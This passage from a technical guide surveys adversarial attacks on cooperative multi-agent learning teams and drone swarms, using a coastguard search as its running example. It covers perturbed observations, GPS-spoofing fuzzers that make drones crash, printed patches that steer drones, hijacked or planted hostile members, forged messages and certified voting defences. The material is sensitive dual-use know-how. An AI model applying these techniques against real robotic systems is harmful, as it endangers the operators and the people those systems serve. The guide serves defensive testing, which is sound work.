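| Drone 2 (+ + − −) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.47 | B |
| Drone 3 (+ − − +) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 | D |

Multiplying the signs of drone 1's and drone 2's errors on each reading gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, and the other two pairs of drones also give zero. So any two drones have errors in the same direction on two readings and in opposite directions on the other two, where their readings now differ by 0.2. If all three had received drone 2's pattern, they would all have flown to B, which is the wrong choice, but they would have stayed together. Opposite errors on all four readings would separate two drones even further, but three drones cannot all have errors opposite to one another's.

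With random signs the attacker might get the same effect, but there is an 18% chance that at least two of the three drones receive identical patterns. Orthogonal patterns guarantee that the drones get different readings, but the drones can still make the same decision. All three patterns raise A, so if A's signal had been the strongest, every drone would still have gone there.

The Hadamard attack takes its patterns from Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1 and −1 whose rows are all orthogonal to one another. The construction that Andam and colleagues use only produces matrices whose size is a power of two, so the attack leaves some readings unaltered when their number is not a power of two. It would change 1,024 of the 1,452 inputs for the pursuit drones.

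### How well the limited attacks worked

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which members collect food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles. They compared these attacks with a white-box attack, an imitation attack that had recordings of actions as well as observations, and several kinds of random noise.

In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat imitation. In the warehouse, they came close to imitation in all but one task. In StarCraft, Misalign beat imitation at many budgets in five of the six battles, and in two it came very close to the white-box attack. The Hadamard attack consistently beat random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but was hardly better in three StarCraft battles. One possible reason is that random patterns are already close to orthogonal when there are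 many inputs, but that can't be the whole explanation because the warehouse robots also have many inputs.

Misalign worked well with observations from only 1,000 time steps, and more data did not consistently improve it. This undermines any defence that depends on keeping an eavesdropper from recording for long. The attack also stayed strong without access to every member, as long as it altered the observations of at least half of them.

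Measuring reward alone would again have missed some of the damage. In the food tasks, Andam and colleagues also measured the change in the team's completion time. It ranged from 6% shorter to 34% longer at a budget of 0.1, and from 12% to 286% longer at 0.75. A search that succeeds two hours late would still suit the smugglers, so the coastguard should record completion times as well as successes.

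The study does not establish how an attacker would gain access to the observations or how easily a defender could detect the attacks. Andam and colleagues also tested no defences, so the results describe only unprotected teams. A defender who adds a filter or a hardened policy would have to rerun the attacks to see whether they still work.

### How one drone's position error makes others collide

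All the attacks described so far deceive a neural network. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, found a flaw in the coordination rule, so even a swarm with no learned component can have it. They simulated swarms in which every drone broadcasts its GPS position and calculates its velocity by adding separate terms: one towards the destination, one away from obstacles and close neighbours, and one that holds the formation together.

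Suppose the formation term pulls a drone sideways towards a neighbour at 0.1 m/s for every metre by which the neighbour is too far away. The drone is passing an obstacle, and the neighbour is on the far side, 5 m too distant. Avoidance pushes the drone clear at 1.5 m/s and the formation term pulls it back at 0.5 m/s, so it moves clear at 1 m/s. If an attacker shifts the neighbour's reported position 10 m farther away, the pull rises to 1.5 m/s and cancels the avoidance term, and the drone flies into the obstacle. An investigator may not suspect the neighbour with the false position, because that drone does not crash.

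Yao and colleagues wrote two tools that search for such cases by fuzzing, or running a system on many generated inputs until something fails. Each tool must find a drone to deceive, another drone that will be harmed as a result, and the right time for the deception. The team used position errors of 5 m and 10 m because most existing defences ignore errors below 10 m as ordinary GPS inaccuracy.

SwarmFuzzGraph runs one undisturbed mission, builds a graph of how strongly the drones influence one another, and starts with the most influential. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the timing of the disturbance so that the victim comes as close as possible to the obstacle. With the Vicsek coordination rule, it found a collision in 48.8% of missions on average. With the Olfati-Saber rule, it found none. In the Olfati-Saber swarms, the graph did not accurately represent the influence between drones,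 and the gradient search tended to overshoot the right timing.

SwarmFuzzBinary relies on fewer assumptions. For each pair of drones, it compares a mission without spoofing to one with spoofing throughout. If the victim passes the obstacle on the left in one mission and on the right in the other, some spoofing duration in between should cause a collision, and the tool finds it by repeatedly halving the interval. This takes about four times as long, but it found failures in 60.2% of missions with Vicsek and 86.5% with Olfati-Saber. The swarms had no collisions in undisturbed missions.

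Larger swarms failed more often. With the Vicsek rule and a 5 m error, SwarmFuzzBinary found a failure in 28% of missions with five drones and 83% with fifteen, because extra drones make the swarm denser and leave less room to manoeuvre. The simulations had no wind, and both rules relied entirely on satellite positions to avoid collisions, so real rates may differ.

The Vicsek algorithm gives formation priority over collision avoidance, so fixing this means changing that balance and checking positions against other sensors. Retraining a vision network would not help. The Olfati-Saber algorithm puts avoidance first but can leave a drone stuck behind an obstacle, where another drone runs into it. A learned policy may have acquired similar priorities that nobody specified, which is a reason to fuzz it too.

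### Printed patterns that mislead a drone's camera

In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) mounted printed patterns on one small drone to steer another, whose network was meant to follow a person, along a path they had chosen. The victim's average distance from that path was 0.57 m without the patterns, 0.47 m with the patterns and no person present, and 0.34 m with both, although the person's own route contributed to the last result. The patterns influenced the victim's flight but fell far short of full control. Drag on the printed sheet also kept the attacking drone slow.

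Hanfeld and colleagues also compared patterns designed for the original network with patterns designed for the compressed version that runs on the drone. The patterns designed for the compressed network worked better on it, in one case with less than half the error. Defenders should therefore test the exact network that the drone will run.

Results from digital tests do not always hold in the air. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) points out that adversarial patterns are less likely to work in aerial images than at ground level, because distance, apparent size, viewing angle, light and weather all vary more. A pattern painted on a boat may therefore fool the coastguard's network in a simulator but fail in real conditions.

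Tests on recorded video can also underestimate an attack. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used printed patterns to make drones that follow a person come dangerously close. The patterns had only moderate success on recorded video, but they were much more effective in physical trials where the camera's distance changed in response to the tracker's output. Each mistake brought the camera nearer, which made the pattern larger in the next image, and tests on recorded video leave out this feedback.

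Xie and colleagues also tried a defence that checks whether the tracked object moves as a person would. It flagged 60.7% of cases with ordinary patterns, but only 2.8% after they redesigned the patterns to pass the check. Testing only the ordinary patterns would have greatly overstated how well the defence works. In both physical studies, the attacks deceived one drone at a time, so the results do not show how far such an error would spread through a team.

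### Recovering a deceived drone

A drone that detects false sensor readings may be able to fly without those sensors for a while. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who makes a surveillance drone's satellite receiver report too great a height. An unprotected drone descends to compensate and eventually lands. The paper's system detects that the reported height doesn't match the motor commands and switches to a recovery controller. This controller replaces the false reading with a height predicted from a physical model of the drone and steers the drone back to a safe altitude.

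One version of the recovery method assumes that every sensor is compromised and relies on the model alone. Another identifies the compromised sensor and keeps using the rest, which made recovery slightly more accurate in tests. The difference matters more in longer attacks because the model's prediction errors accumulate. For example, an unmodelled updraught of 0.5 m/s would make the predicted height wrong by 10 m after 20 seconds.

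Planners have to choose the safe destinations before the mission, and the method fails if those places prove unsafe. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose that a language model could choose them in flight, but they had not yet evaluated this. Recovery also begins only after detection, and the errors that Yao and colleagues used are small enough for many detectors to miss. In a swarm, a drone that suddenly climbs to safety also disturbs its neighbours, so the coastguard should test the whole team while one member is recovering.

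### Choosing a test

The choice of test follows from the threat model, except that a white-box test is worth running even if the attacker will never have the model's weights, because it takes the defender little effort and finds weaknesses that limited attacks miss.

| What the attacker can do | Test to run | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights and alter observations | White-box attack on reward, then on safety cost | Larger budgets and stronger searches |
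| Record observations and actions | Imitation, with an adaptive choice of victim | Attackers who obtain the weights |
| Record observations only | Misalign | Attacks aimed at particular actions |
| Alter observations blindly | Hadamard patterns and random noise | Any attacker who can read something |
| Fake positions | Fuzzing of the whole swarm | Timings and layouts that the search missed |
| Place objects in view | Printed patterns in physical trials | Other weather, distances and cameras |

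The size of the disturbance also has to come from the threat model. The coastguard's smugglers can shift a satellite position by up to 2 km, and a test that changes each input by at most 0.05 may not cover that. The coastguard should also test errors of 5 m, since a drone may reject a 2 km jump but accept a small one.

A pass means only that one search, within its budget, failed to push the team below the chosen standard. An attack that does so may still exist. SwarmFuzzGraph would have passed Olfati-Saber swarms, but SwarmFuzzBinary found failures in most of their missions. Before trusting a pass, the coastguard can run the same tool on a deliberately weakened version of the team. If the tool finds no failures in that version, the tool is probably faulty.

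## Testing against a hijacked or planted member

A hostile member can mislead a team without tampering with anyone's sensors. The others observe and respond to it, so it only has to behave in a way that makes their usual responses mistakes. When an attacker's behaviour is learned for this purpose, researchers call it an adversarial policy.

Suppose three of the coastguard's drones share 12 km of straight coast. Each drone searches the stretch closer to it than to any other drone, and keeps returning to the middle of that stretch. The boat is at km 3, and the smugglers have hijacked the middle drone.

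| Middle drone | The other two settle at | Nobody searches | Boat at km 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, at km 6 | km 2 and 10 | – | Found |
| Absent | km 3 and 9 | – | Found, perhaps later |
| Broken camera, at km 6 | km 2 and 10 | km 4 to 8 | Found |
| Hostile, at km 3 | km 1 and 9 | km 2 to 6 | Missed |

When the hijacked drone moves to km 3, its neighbour moves back to km 1, which leaves the boat in the hijacked drone's stretch. The hijacked drone reports its positions accurately. Its only false report is that it has found nothing, and no other drone visits the stretch to reveal the error. A broken camera would also leave 4 km unsearched, but an attacker can choose where that gap falls.

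*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) studies this kind of attack on a swarm that spreads out to cover an area. The hostile robot manipulates the others through its movements, and it generally benefits when the swarm communicates those movements accurately. Checking reported positions against other sensors therefore gives little protection. Unusual movement is also hard to define, because a robot's normal path depends on the shape of the area and where the other robots are.

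### From one opponent to a team

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated adversarial policies in 2019 using games between two simulated robots. In one game from their paper, *Adversarial Policies*, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The team took a runner that other researchers had trained, kept its network fixed, and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error. The team could observe the runner's actions but did not use its weights.

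Fixing the victim makes the attacker's problem much easier. If the victim chooses action $a_v$ with probability $\pi_v(a_v \mid s)$, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, with the transition rule

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v).$$

Ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can then find the attack. Finding it took less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victims.

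An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against this runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up and mostly lay on the ground in contorted positions. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so unusual behaviour alone did not defeat the runner. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by fixing the runner's readings of it at a typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, which shows that the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

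A team is harder to attack than a single agent because it has several victims that respond to one another. The others may also make up for one member's mistake so that it does no lasting harm, which Zhu and colleagues call cooperative resistance. An attacker therefore has to find mistakes that are harmful in combination.

In 2022, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained a hostile teammate in StarCraft. It hid behind the others while they fought, then walked forward and died once they were all dead. They concluded that its behaviour had disrupted its teammates' decisions. That may be right, but hiding also left the team one unit short in the battle, and it might have lost for that reason alone.

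### How Adversarial Minority Influence works

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed specifically for teams. The attack's name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means that a few people sway the majority. The attacker controls one member, which it cannot choose, and has no access to the other members' weights, rewards or observations. It trains in a simulator, where it has the full state and a reward for its own goal. After deployment, it uses only its own observations.

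Training repeats four steps:

1. Predict the victims' reactions. A network learns from recorded runs to predict each victim's next action from the current state and everybody's current actions.
2. Measure the influence on each victim. The attacker averages the predictions over all the actions that its own policy might take in that state. The average, $\bar{p}_i$, gives the probability of each action that victim $i$ might take next.
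3. Choose a bad target for each victim. A second learning program, the targeted adversarial oracle, has access to the full state and picks an action $a_i^\tau$ for every victim. It learns by trial and error which combinations of targets serve the attacker best in the long run.
4. Combine the rewards. The attacker's policy receives the reward for its own goal, $r^\alpha$, plus a bonus for moving the victims towards their targets:

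$$r^{\text{AMI}} = r^\alpha + \lambda \sum_i d(\bar{p}_i, a_i^\tau).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and $d$ is higher the closer a victim comes to its target. When the victim chooses among separate actions, $d$ is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a probability of 1 for the target action and 0 for the others. Suppose a drone's target is north, and the predicted probabilities are 0.2 for north, 0.7 for east and 0.1 for staying put. Then $d = -(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1) = -1.6$. If the attacker acts differently and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, $d$ rises to −1.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attacker gains 0.06 in reward.

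The oracle adjusts its targets to what the attacker can achieve. In one StarCraft battle, it set definite targets for two victims that were easy to influence and varied the target for a third that was not. When a victim was hard to influence, keeping it from choosing its best action was enough. The attacker needs the oracle only during training.

### Why mutual information is a poor measure of influence

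Researchers who train cooperative teams often measure influence with mutual information, which is how much one member's action reveals about another's. For the attacker's action $a^\alpha$ and a victim's next action $a_i$, in a given situation, it is

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i) = H(a_i) - H(a_i \mid a^\alpha).$$

Here $H(a_i)$ is the uncertainty about the victim's action, and $H(a_i \mid a^\alpha)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the attacker's action.

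Suppose a neighbouring drone turns left or right equally often, following a plan it made earlier. A hijacked drone has recognised the plan from the neighbour's flight so far, and always turns the same way just before it. The hijacked drone's turn predicts the neighbour's perfectly, so the mutual information between the two turns is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, even though the hijacked drone had no effect on the neighbour's choice.

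A learning attacker will tend to find this shortcut, because it can change its own policy but not the victims'. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore drop the term $H(a_i \mid a^\alpha)$, which rewards the attacker for matching the victims. The remaining term averages over the attacker's possible actions, so copying a neighbour brings no extra reward. Used alone, this term would reward the attacker for making the victims as unpredictable as possible, so the final measure uses the oracle's targets instead of randomness.

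Experiments supported the change. When Li, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker a bonus for mutual information, it often did worse than without one, and larger bonuses weakened it further.

### The trial with real robots

Li, Guo and colleagues tested Adversarial Minority Influence on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had learned in simulation to gather from random positions in an indoor arena. One robot was hostile, and its reward rose with the distances between the robots. They ran this attack and four earlier ones ten times each on the real robots. Adversarial Minority Influence beat the best of the earlier attacks by 5.43 reward points on average, and its advantage over each of the four was statistically significant. They believed this was the first real-world evaluation of an adversarial policy.

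The score is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because it includes the attacker's own distance from the group. An attacker can raise it just by driving away, as the robots trained with the earlier methods did while the honest robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one honest robot left the majority and gathered with the attacker. No other method achieved this, and driving away would be unlikely to draw another robot along by itself. However, the success was modest, since most of the group still met.

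Li, Guo and colleagues also compared the five attacks on 12 simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft battles, and in the other six each member controlled some of the joints of one simulated body. Their own attack was the strongest in ten. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the hostile unit drew some of its teammates off course, so the team arrived in two groups and the first met the whole enemy force alone. The team also spread its fire over many enemies.

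The robot trial shows that an adversarial policy trained in a simulator can work on physical machines under favourable conditions. The arena was small and indoors, the victims' policies were fixed, and the attacker could practise against them in a simulator that supplied the full state. Li, Guo and colleagues tested no defence. To use this attack, the smugglers would need a good simulation of the coastguard's drones, including working copies of the drones' policies. They could get the policies from a captured drone, but they would still need the rest of the simulation.

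Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose own attack perturbs observations, object that control over a member's actions is a strong assumption and rare in practice. They also argue that always attacking through the same member is inefficient, because the most important member changes with the situation. The coastguard can accept both points and still run the test, because its threat model includes one hijacked drone, and smugglers who have captured one cannot switch to another at will. But it should repeat the test with each drone in turn as the hostile one, because Li, Guo and colleagues always used the first member.

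Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The victims may have failed either because the attacker influenced them or because they had lost an ally. In their own experiments, making one member act at random was enough to sharply increase a team's failures. Li, Guo and colleagues compared their attack only with other attacks, so their scores cannot separate the two explanations.

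### Planted traitors and hostile bystanders

A test can avoid losing an honest member's work by adding a hostile member instead of converting an honest one. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) kept all six units of a StarCraft team that won nearly every battle against six enemies, and added one to three traitors. The traitors could not attack their teammates but could collide with them.

The traitors' basic reward was the negative of the team's. Chen, Liao and colleagues added a bonus for pushing the honest units into unfamiliar positions, where their training would help them least. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained one network to reproduce the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed, from the honest units' positions. The prediction error $E(s)$ is small for positions like those it has trained on and large for new ones. The bonus at each step is

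$$\gamma E(s_{t+1}) - E(s_t).$$

These bonuses cancel when added up over a battle with the usual discounting, leaving only a term for the starting position, which the traitor cannot affect. They therefore help the traitor find harmful behaviour without changing which behaviour is best for it.

Chen, Liao and colleagues compared these traitors with ones that stood still, moved at random, or were trained without the bonus. The traitors trained with the bonus lowered the team's win rate most, and their advantage over those trained without it was clearest when there were two or more traitors. Traitors trained with the bonus bumped into the honest units at the start, then moved back and forth at the edge of the units' field of view, whereas those trained without it tended to run away. The experiment rules out lost labour as the explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of what the honest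 units observed, because the successful traitors also physically got in their way.

Peng and colleagues used attackers from outside the team. These are neutral bystanders, such as other cars on the road, that share the victims' environment but take no direct part in their task. The attackers have no access to the victims' rewards or to the full state during a run. They learn from the outcome, using a network that retains past observations to estimate how much each step contributed to it.

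In StarCraft, the bystanders cut one eight-unit team's win rate from 95% to 8%. In a simulated road intersection, three hostile cars cut a single victim's success rate from 72% to 28%. The StarCraft victims had trained among bystanders that moved at random, so the presence of strangers alone is unlikely to explain their losses. But the attackers needed about two million practice runs on the eight-unit map, far more than the smugglers could manage without a simulator. These results give the coastguard a reason to include non-members, such as a fishing boat or a hobbyist's drone, in its tests.

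*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another attack, which strikes one member and then the teammates that come to its aid. In one StarCraft battle, these teammates included a healer and a guard. Unlike hijacking a single drone, this attack requires access to several members.

### How many hostile members to test

More attackers usually do more harm, as both Peng and colleagues and Chen, Liao and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues proved that the added safety cost has an upper limit, which grows with the square of the number of deceived members. The actual harm may be lower, but this limit is a reason not to assume that two hostile members are only twice as bad as one.

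Free-riders try to profit from a team rather than destroy it, so adding more of them may not make an attack worse. *Learning to Contest* (2026) tested a six-member team trained to resist free-riders, with up to four members defecting. A lone free-rider was the worst case. Two or more gained almost no advantage, because fewer members were cooperating and there was less to take. Testers should therefore start with one hostile member and work up to the limit in the threat model, since a test with the largest number may not cover the smaller ones.

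### Separating influence from lost labour

Finally, the coastguard wants to know why its search fails when one drone is hostile. A fall in the team's reward does not show the cause. Gross and colleagues acknowledge the same limit when looking for coordination failures, because a low total reward may come from incompatible choices or from one member acting badly.

The solution is to replace the hostile drone with several harmless ones in turn and compare the results. In the invented figures below, the coastguard runs 100 simulated searches for each version of the tenth drone, using the same set of starting positions for all versions.

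| Tenth drone | Searches that find the boat in time |
|---|---|
| Honest | 95 |
| Absent | 90 |
| Present but idle | 84 |
| Moving at random | 78 |
| Trained to sabotage | 41 |
| Trained to sabotage, but hidden from the others | 75 |

Of the 54 lost searches, 37 are due to behaviour that the attacker had to learn, so comparing only the honest and hostile drones would overstate the effect of sabotage. Five are lost because there is one drone fewer. Another six are lost when the drone is present but idle, because the others leave work to it. Bjerknes and Winfield also found with their flock that a useless member can do more harm than a missing one. Random movement accounts for the remaining six.

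The last row uses the hidden-opponent test from *Adversarial Policies*. The simulator replaces the other drones' readings of the hostile drone with readings of an honest drone doing its normal job. Performance recovers almost to the level for random movement, so nearly all the harm the hostile drone learned to cause came through what the others observed. If performance had stayed near 41, the coastguard would have needed to look for collisions, blocked routes or false reports instead.

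Hiding a member can itself do harm because the others lose useful information. In the humanoid game, the runner lost 78% of games against an ordinary blocker it could not observe and 47% against one it could. The coastguard should therefore also run the test with an honest drone hidden.

Ten runs per row would be too few for this comparison. A success rate of 70% measured over ten runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between an idle drone and a random one. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 points.

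The breakdown helps to choose a remedy. Spare drones replace lost labour but do little against a drone that can draw the spares away too. If the harm comes through observation, the coastguard has to change how drones respond to one another, for example by training them with hostile members or excluding suspects. The rule requiring reports from two drones would also help in the coastal example.

Even a careful comparison measures only the effect of the hostile behaviour that the test found. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) gives a way to express what the test misses, for teams under one central policy. Suppose the best possible policy guarantees a reward of 80 against any attack that the threat model allows. The team's actual policy earns 75 against the tested attack but would earn only 50 against the worst one. The test measures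 a shortfall of 5 instead of the true 30 because it did not include the worst attack.

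## Testing and protecting messages between members

The hijacked drone in the coastal example did its damage mainly by moving, but a hijacked drone can also fly as an uncompromised one would and do harm only by sending false radio messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, consider this stealthier because the members' movements don't reveal who sent the false message.

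### Why valid keys are not enough

Engineers can fix a team's vocabulary in advance, with messages such as "inlet 12 searched", or let the members learn what to send. Learned messages, like the features that cars share, are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, shaped by training to raise the team's reward. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses StarCraft teams whose messages contain the sender's last action and 32 other variables, each with 32 possible values. An observer could compare the action with what the sender did, but could not read the other variables.

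Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. Authentication adds a code that only the holder of a key can produce, so the receiver can tell who sent the message and whether anyone altered it. The coastguard needs authentication as well as encryption so that its drones can reject the smugglers' 50 false messages a minute. Neither protects against a hijacked drone, because it encrypts and signs its false messages with valid keys.

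Giving each drone its own key can limit the damage from a hijacking. The hijacked drone can then send messages only in its own name, so it counts as one dishonest member. If ten drones share a key, one hijacked drone can pose as the other nine, and any defence that relies on an honest majority fails.

### One receiver or every receiver

In a broadcast attack, the attacker alters a message before it goes out, so every receiver gets the same false version. In a single-victim attack, the attacker alters only the copies that one member receives. A hijacked drone can do either, since it can send each teammate a different message.

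Conflicting messages and broadcast lies need different checks. If one drone receives "inlet 12 searched" and the others receive "inlet 12 not searched", the drones can expose the attack by comparing copies. Copies of a broadcast lie all match, so comparing them doesn't help, but the lie reaches every drone, and any of them may have seen something that contradicts it. The coastguard should test both attacks and count liars separately for each receiver, because an attacker who tampers with individual radio links can corrupt different senders' messages to different drones.

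### Finding the weakest message

The gradient attack in *Finding the Weakest Link*, which Standen and colleagues published in May 2026, deceives one victim at a time. The attacker knows the victims' networks completely and can intercept and change messages. The victims estimate how much reward will follow each action and take the one with the highest estimate.

The usual attack makes the victim do anything other than its preferred action, which may be harmless if the second choice is nearly as good. Standen and colleagues therefore propose two other loss functions. The maximum loss pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst, which does more harm but is harder to induce. The weighted loss is a compromise. If $Q(a)$ is the victim's estimate for action $a$, and $d(a)$ is how far that falls below its best estimate, the attacker changes the messages to increase

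$$L_w = \sum_a \frac{d(a)}{\sum_b d(b)} \log p(a), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}.$$

Suppose a drone expects a reward of 10 from flying north, 9.5 from flying east and 2 from hovering. The usual attack will probably make it fly east, which reduces its expected reward by 0.5. The maximum loss counts only hovering. The weighted loss gives hovering 94% of the weight and flying east 6%.

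To find the weakest message, the attacker calculates how steeply the loss changes with each number in each message (the gradient), then adds up the absolute values for each message. If the two numbers in one message have gradients of 0.3 and −0.5, that message scores 0.8. The attacker selects the highest-scoring messages to alter, targets the member whose selected messages have the largest combined score, and attacks only when that score passes a threshold.

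Standen and colleagues tested their methods in 30 scenarios, combining five games, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies. The methods improved the attack in half of the scenarios. In 29 of them, choosing messages by score worked about as well as, or better than, choosing them at random.

The largest effects came in a traffic game where up to 20 cars share their observations and decide whether to stop or go. Runs without an attack averaged 0.14 collisions. The maximum-loss version of the attack raised this to 18 when it struck in about half of the time steps. An older method of choosing the moment and the victim changed the victim's decision every time it struck, but runs averaged only 0.16 collisions. With two actions there is only one wrong action to induce, so the difference probably comes from which cars the attacks hit and when. For example, making a car stop on an empty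 road does no harm. A tester who counted only changed decisions would have rated the two attacks equally strong.

In the same traffic game, the attacks did far less damage against a learned protocol with only four possible messages, where the worst result was 0.67 collisions. Standen and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a simple defence for such protocols, which is to replace every incoming message with the nearest valid one. Their valid messages were pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two were at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, which never brings it closer to a wrong message than to the right one. This defence would force the attacker to replace whole messages, but a hijacked member can already do that.

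The results apply to undefended teams and an attacker with full knowledge. In a navigation game, several attacks helped the team, raising its reward from 1.56 to about 2 when they struck in a quarter of the time steps. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams were not as well trained as their method assumes, since a well-trained victim's first choice should be hard to improve on.

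### Acting on small subsets of messages

A defence that works only against small changes is of little use here, because a liar can send anything. Sun and colleagues therefore put no limit on how much a message changes, only on how many messages are false. Their method, the Ablated Message Ensemble, works in two stages:

1. In training, each member receives a random subset of $k$ messages at every step, and learns to act on its own observations and that subset alone. There is no attacker.
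2. In use, the member runs the same network once for every possible subset of $k$ messages. If it chooses among separate actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its action is a set of numbers, such as a velocity, it takes the median of each number.

In a team of nine, each member receives eight messages. It runs the network once for each subset of two messages, which makes $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ runs. If two senders send false messages, the messages from the other six form $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ clean subsets, and each of the remaining 13 subsets contains at least one false message. An action with more than 13 votes must therefore have a vote from at least one clean subset, even if the false messages determine all 13 of the other votes.

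More than half of the subsets must be clean for the median of their outputs to be sure to lie between the lowest and highest clean outputs. Subsets of two just meet this condition, with 15 of 28 clean, but subsets of three do not, with only 20 of 56 clean.

| Nine members | Subsets of one | Subsets of two | Subsets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| Clean with one liar | 7 | 21 | 35 |
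| Clean with two liars | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Clean with three liars | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Needed for the median | more than 4 | more than 14 | more than 28 |

With $N$ members and $C$ liars, the condition for a vote is that the winning action has more than

$$\binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

votes. The condition for a median is

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

An engineer can check the median condition before take-off, because it depends only on the three numbers. The voting condition also depends on how far the honest messages agree, so each member has to count the votes at every step. With subsets of two, the clean subsets can meet the voting condition on their own if 14 of the 15 agree. With subsets of three, an action needs more than 36 votes and there are only 20 clean subsets, so the members sending false messages can always stop an action from getting enough votes. A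 drone whose winning action has too few votes could use only its own sensors for that step.

Smaller subsets tolerate more liars but give the member less information to act on. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest subset that meets the median condition. For the coastguard's ten drones, that is four messages if there is one liar and two messages if there are two.

### What the certificate leaves open

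Sun and colleagues call an action benign if at least one clean subset would have produced it. The voting certificate guarantees that the member takes a benign action whenever the condition holds, whatever method the liars use. The median certificate is weaker because it only guarantees that each number in the action stays within the range of the benign actions.

A benign action can still be a bad one. Suppose 13 of the 15 clean subsets vote for north, and the other two, which contain the least informative messages, vote for east. If the liars make all 13 of their subsets vote for east, it wins by 15 votes to 13. The condition holds and the action is benign, but the liars have overturned the choice of almost every clean subset.

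Taking the median can also turn safe suggestions into an unsafe action. If some clean subsets suggest 40 mph and others 50 mph, a median of 45 mph is probably safe. But if half of the outputs steer a drone to the left of a mast and half to the right, the median may send it into the mast. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range spanned by the clean subsets' outputs can contain unsafe actions.

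They also derive guarantees for the total reward. With voting, if the condition holds at every step, the reward cannot fall below the worst that the member could have earned by acting on random clean subsets. With medians, the guaranteed reward is the unattacked reward minus

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the benign range, $\epsilon_P$ is the largest difference in what happens next, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward, in absolute value, that any policy could earn. Suppose $\epsilon_R = 0.1$, $\epsilon_P = 0.02$, $V_{\max} = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The formula then allows a loss of 109, but the best and worst possible totals differ by at most 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It becomes useful only when the benign actions are nearly interchangeable or later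 rewards count for little. Both reward guarantees also cover one member while the others follow fixed policies, so they do not bound the loss when several deceived members react to one another.

The defence assumes that fewer than half of the incoming messages are false, so at most three of a member's eight teammates can be sending false messages. It also works best when honest messages overlap. If only one drone has sighted the boat, its message appears in seven of the 28 subsets, so the sighting can get at most seven votes and is suppressed just as a lone false report would be.

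Larger teams need many more runs of the network. A member of a 100-drone team would have to evaluate 4,851 subsets of two at every step. Sun and colleagues let it evaluate only a sample of these, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. In the nine-member example with two liars, sampling five subsets gives a 57% chance at each step that most of them are clean.

### Tests against attackers that learn

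Sun and colleagues tested the method in two main tasks. In one, nine members look for food of their own colour and tell one another where they have seen it. In the other, ten distributors report customer demand so that each can decide how much to stock. The attackers learned by trial and error which messages most reduced one victim's reward.

With subsets of two, the victim's reward stayed close to its unattacked level when there were one or two liars. With three liars, more than the theory covers, the reward fell but remained higher than with the alternatives. Members that had trained against an attacker did no better than undefended ones, and under strong attacks both groups sometimes did worse than members that did not communicate. The method also worked in a task where nine members use learned messages to classify handwritten digits together.

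The coastguard should copy the comparison with a team that does not communicate. If a team under attack does worse than the same team trained to work without radio, its messages are doing more harm than good.

The two main tasks are easier to defend than a drone search, because the members' actions do not affect one another. A deceived distributor orders the wrong stock, but no other member reacts to the mistake. The tests therefore do not measure how an error would spread through a team that has to coordinate its movements.

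Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the method independently in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* and got less favourable results. It gave some protection in their three tasks, but performance was poor even without an attack, which they attribute to the method's reliance on consensus. In one of the tasks, each member knows only where its own treasure is and needs the others to collect it, so every useful message contains information that no other message does.

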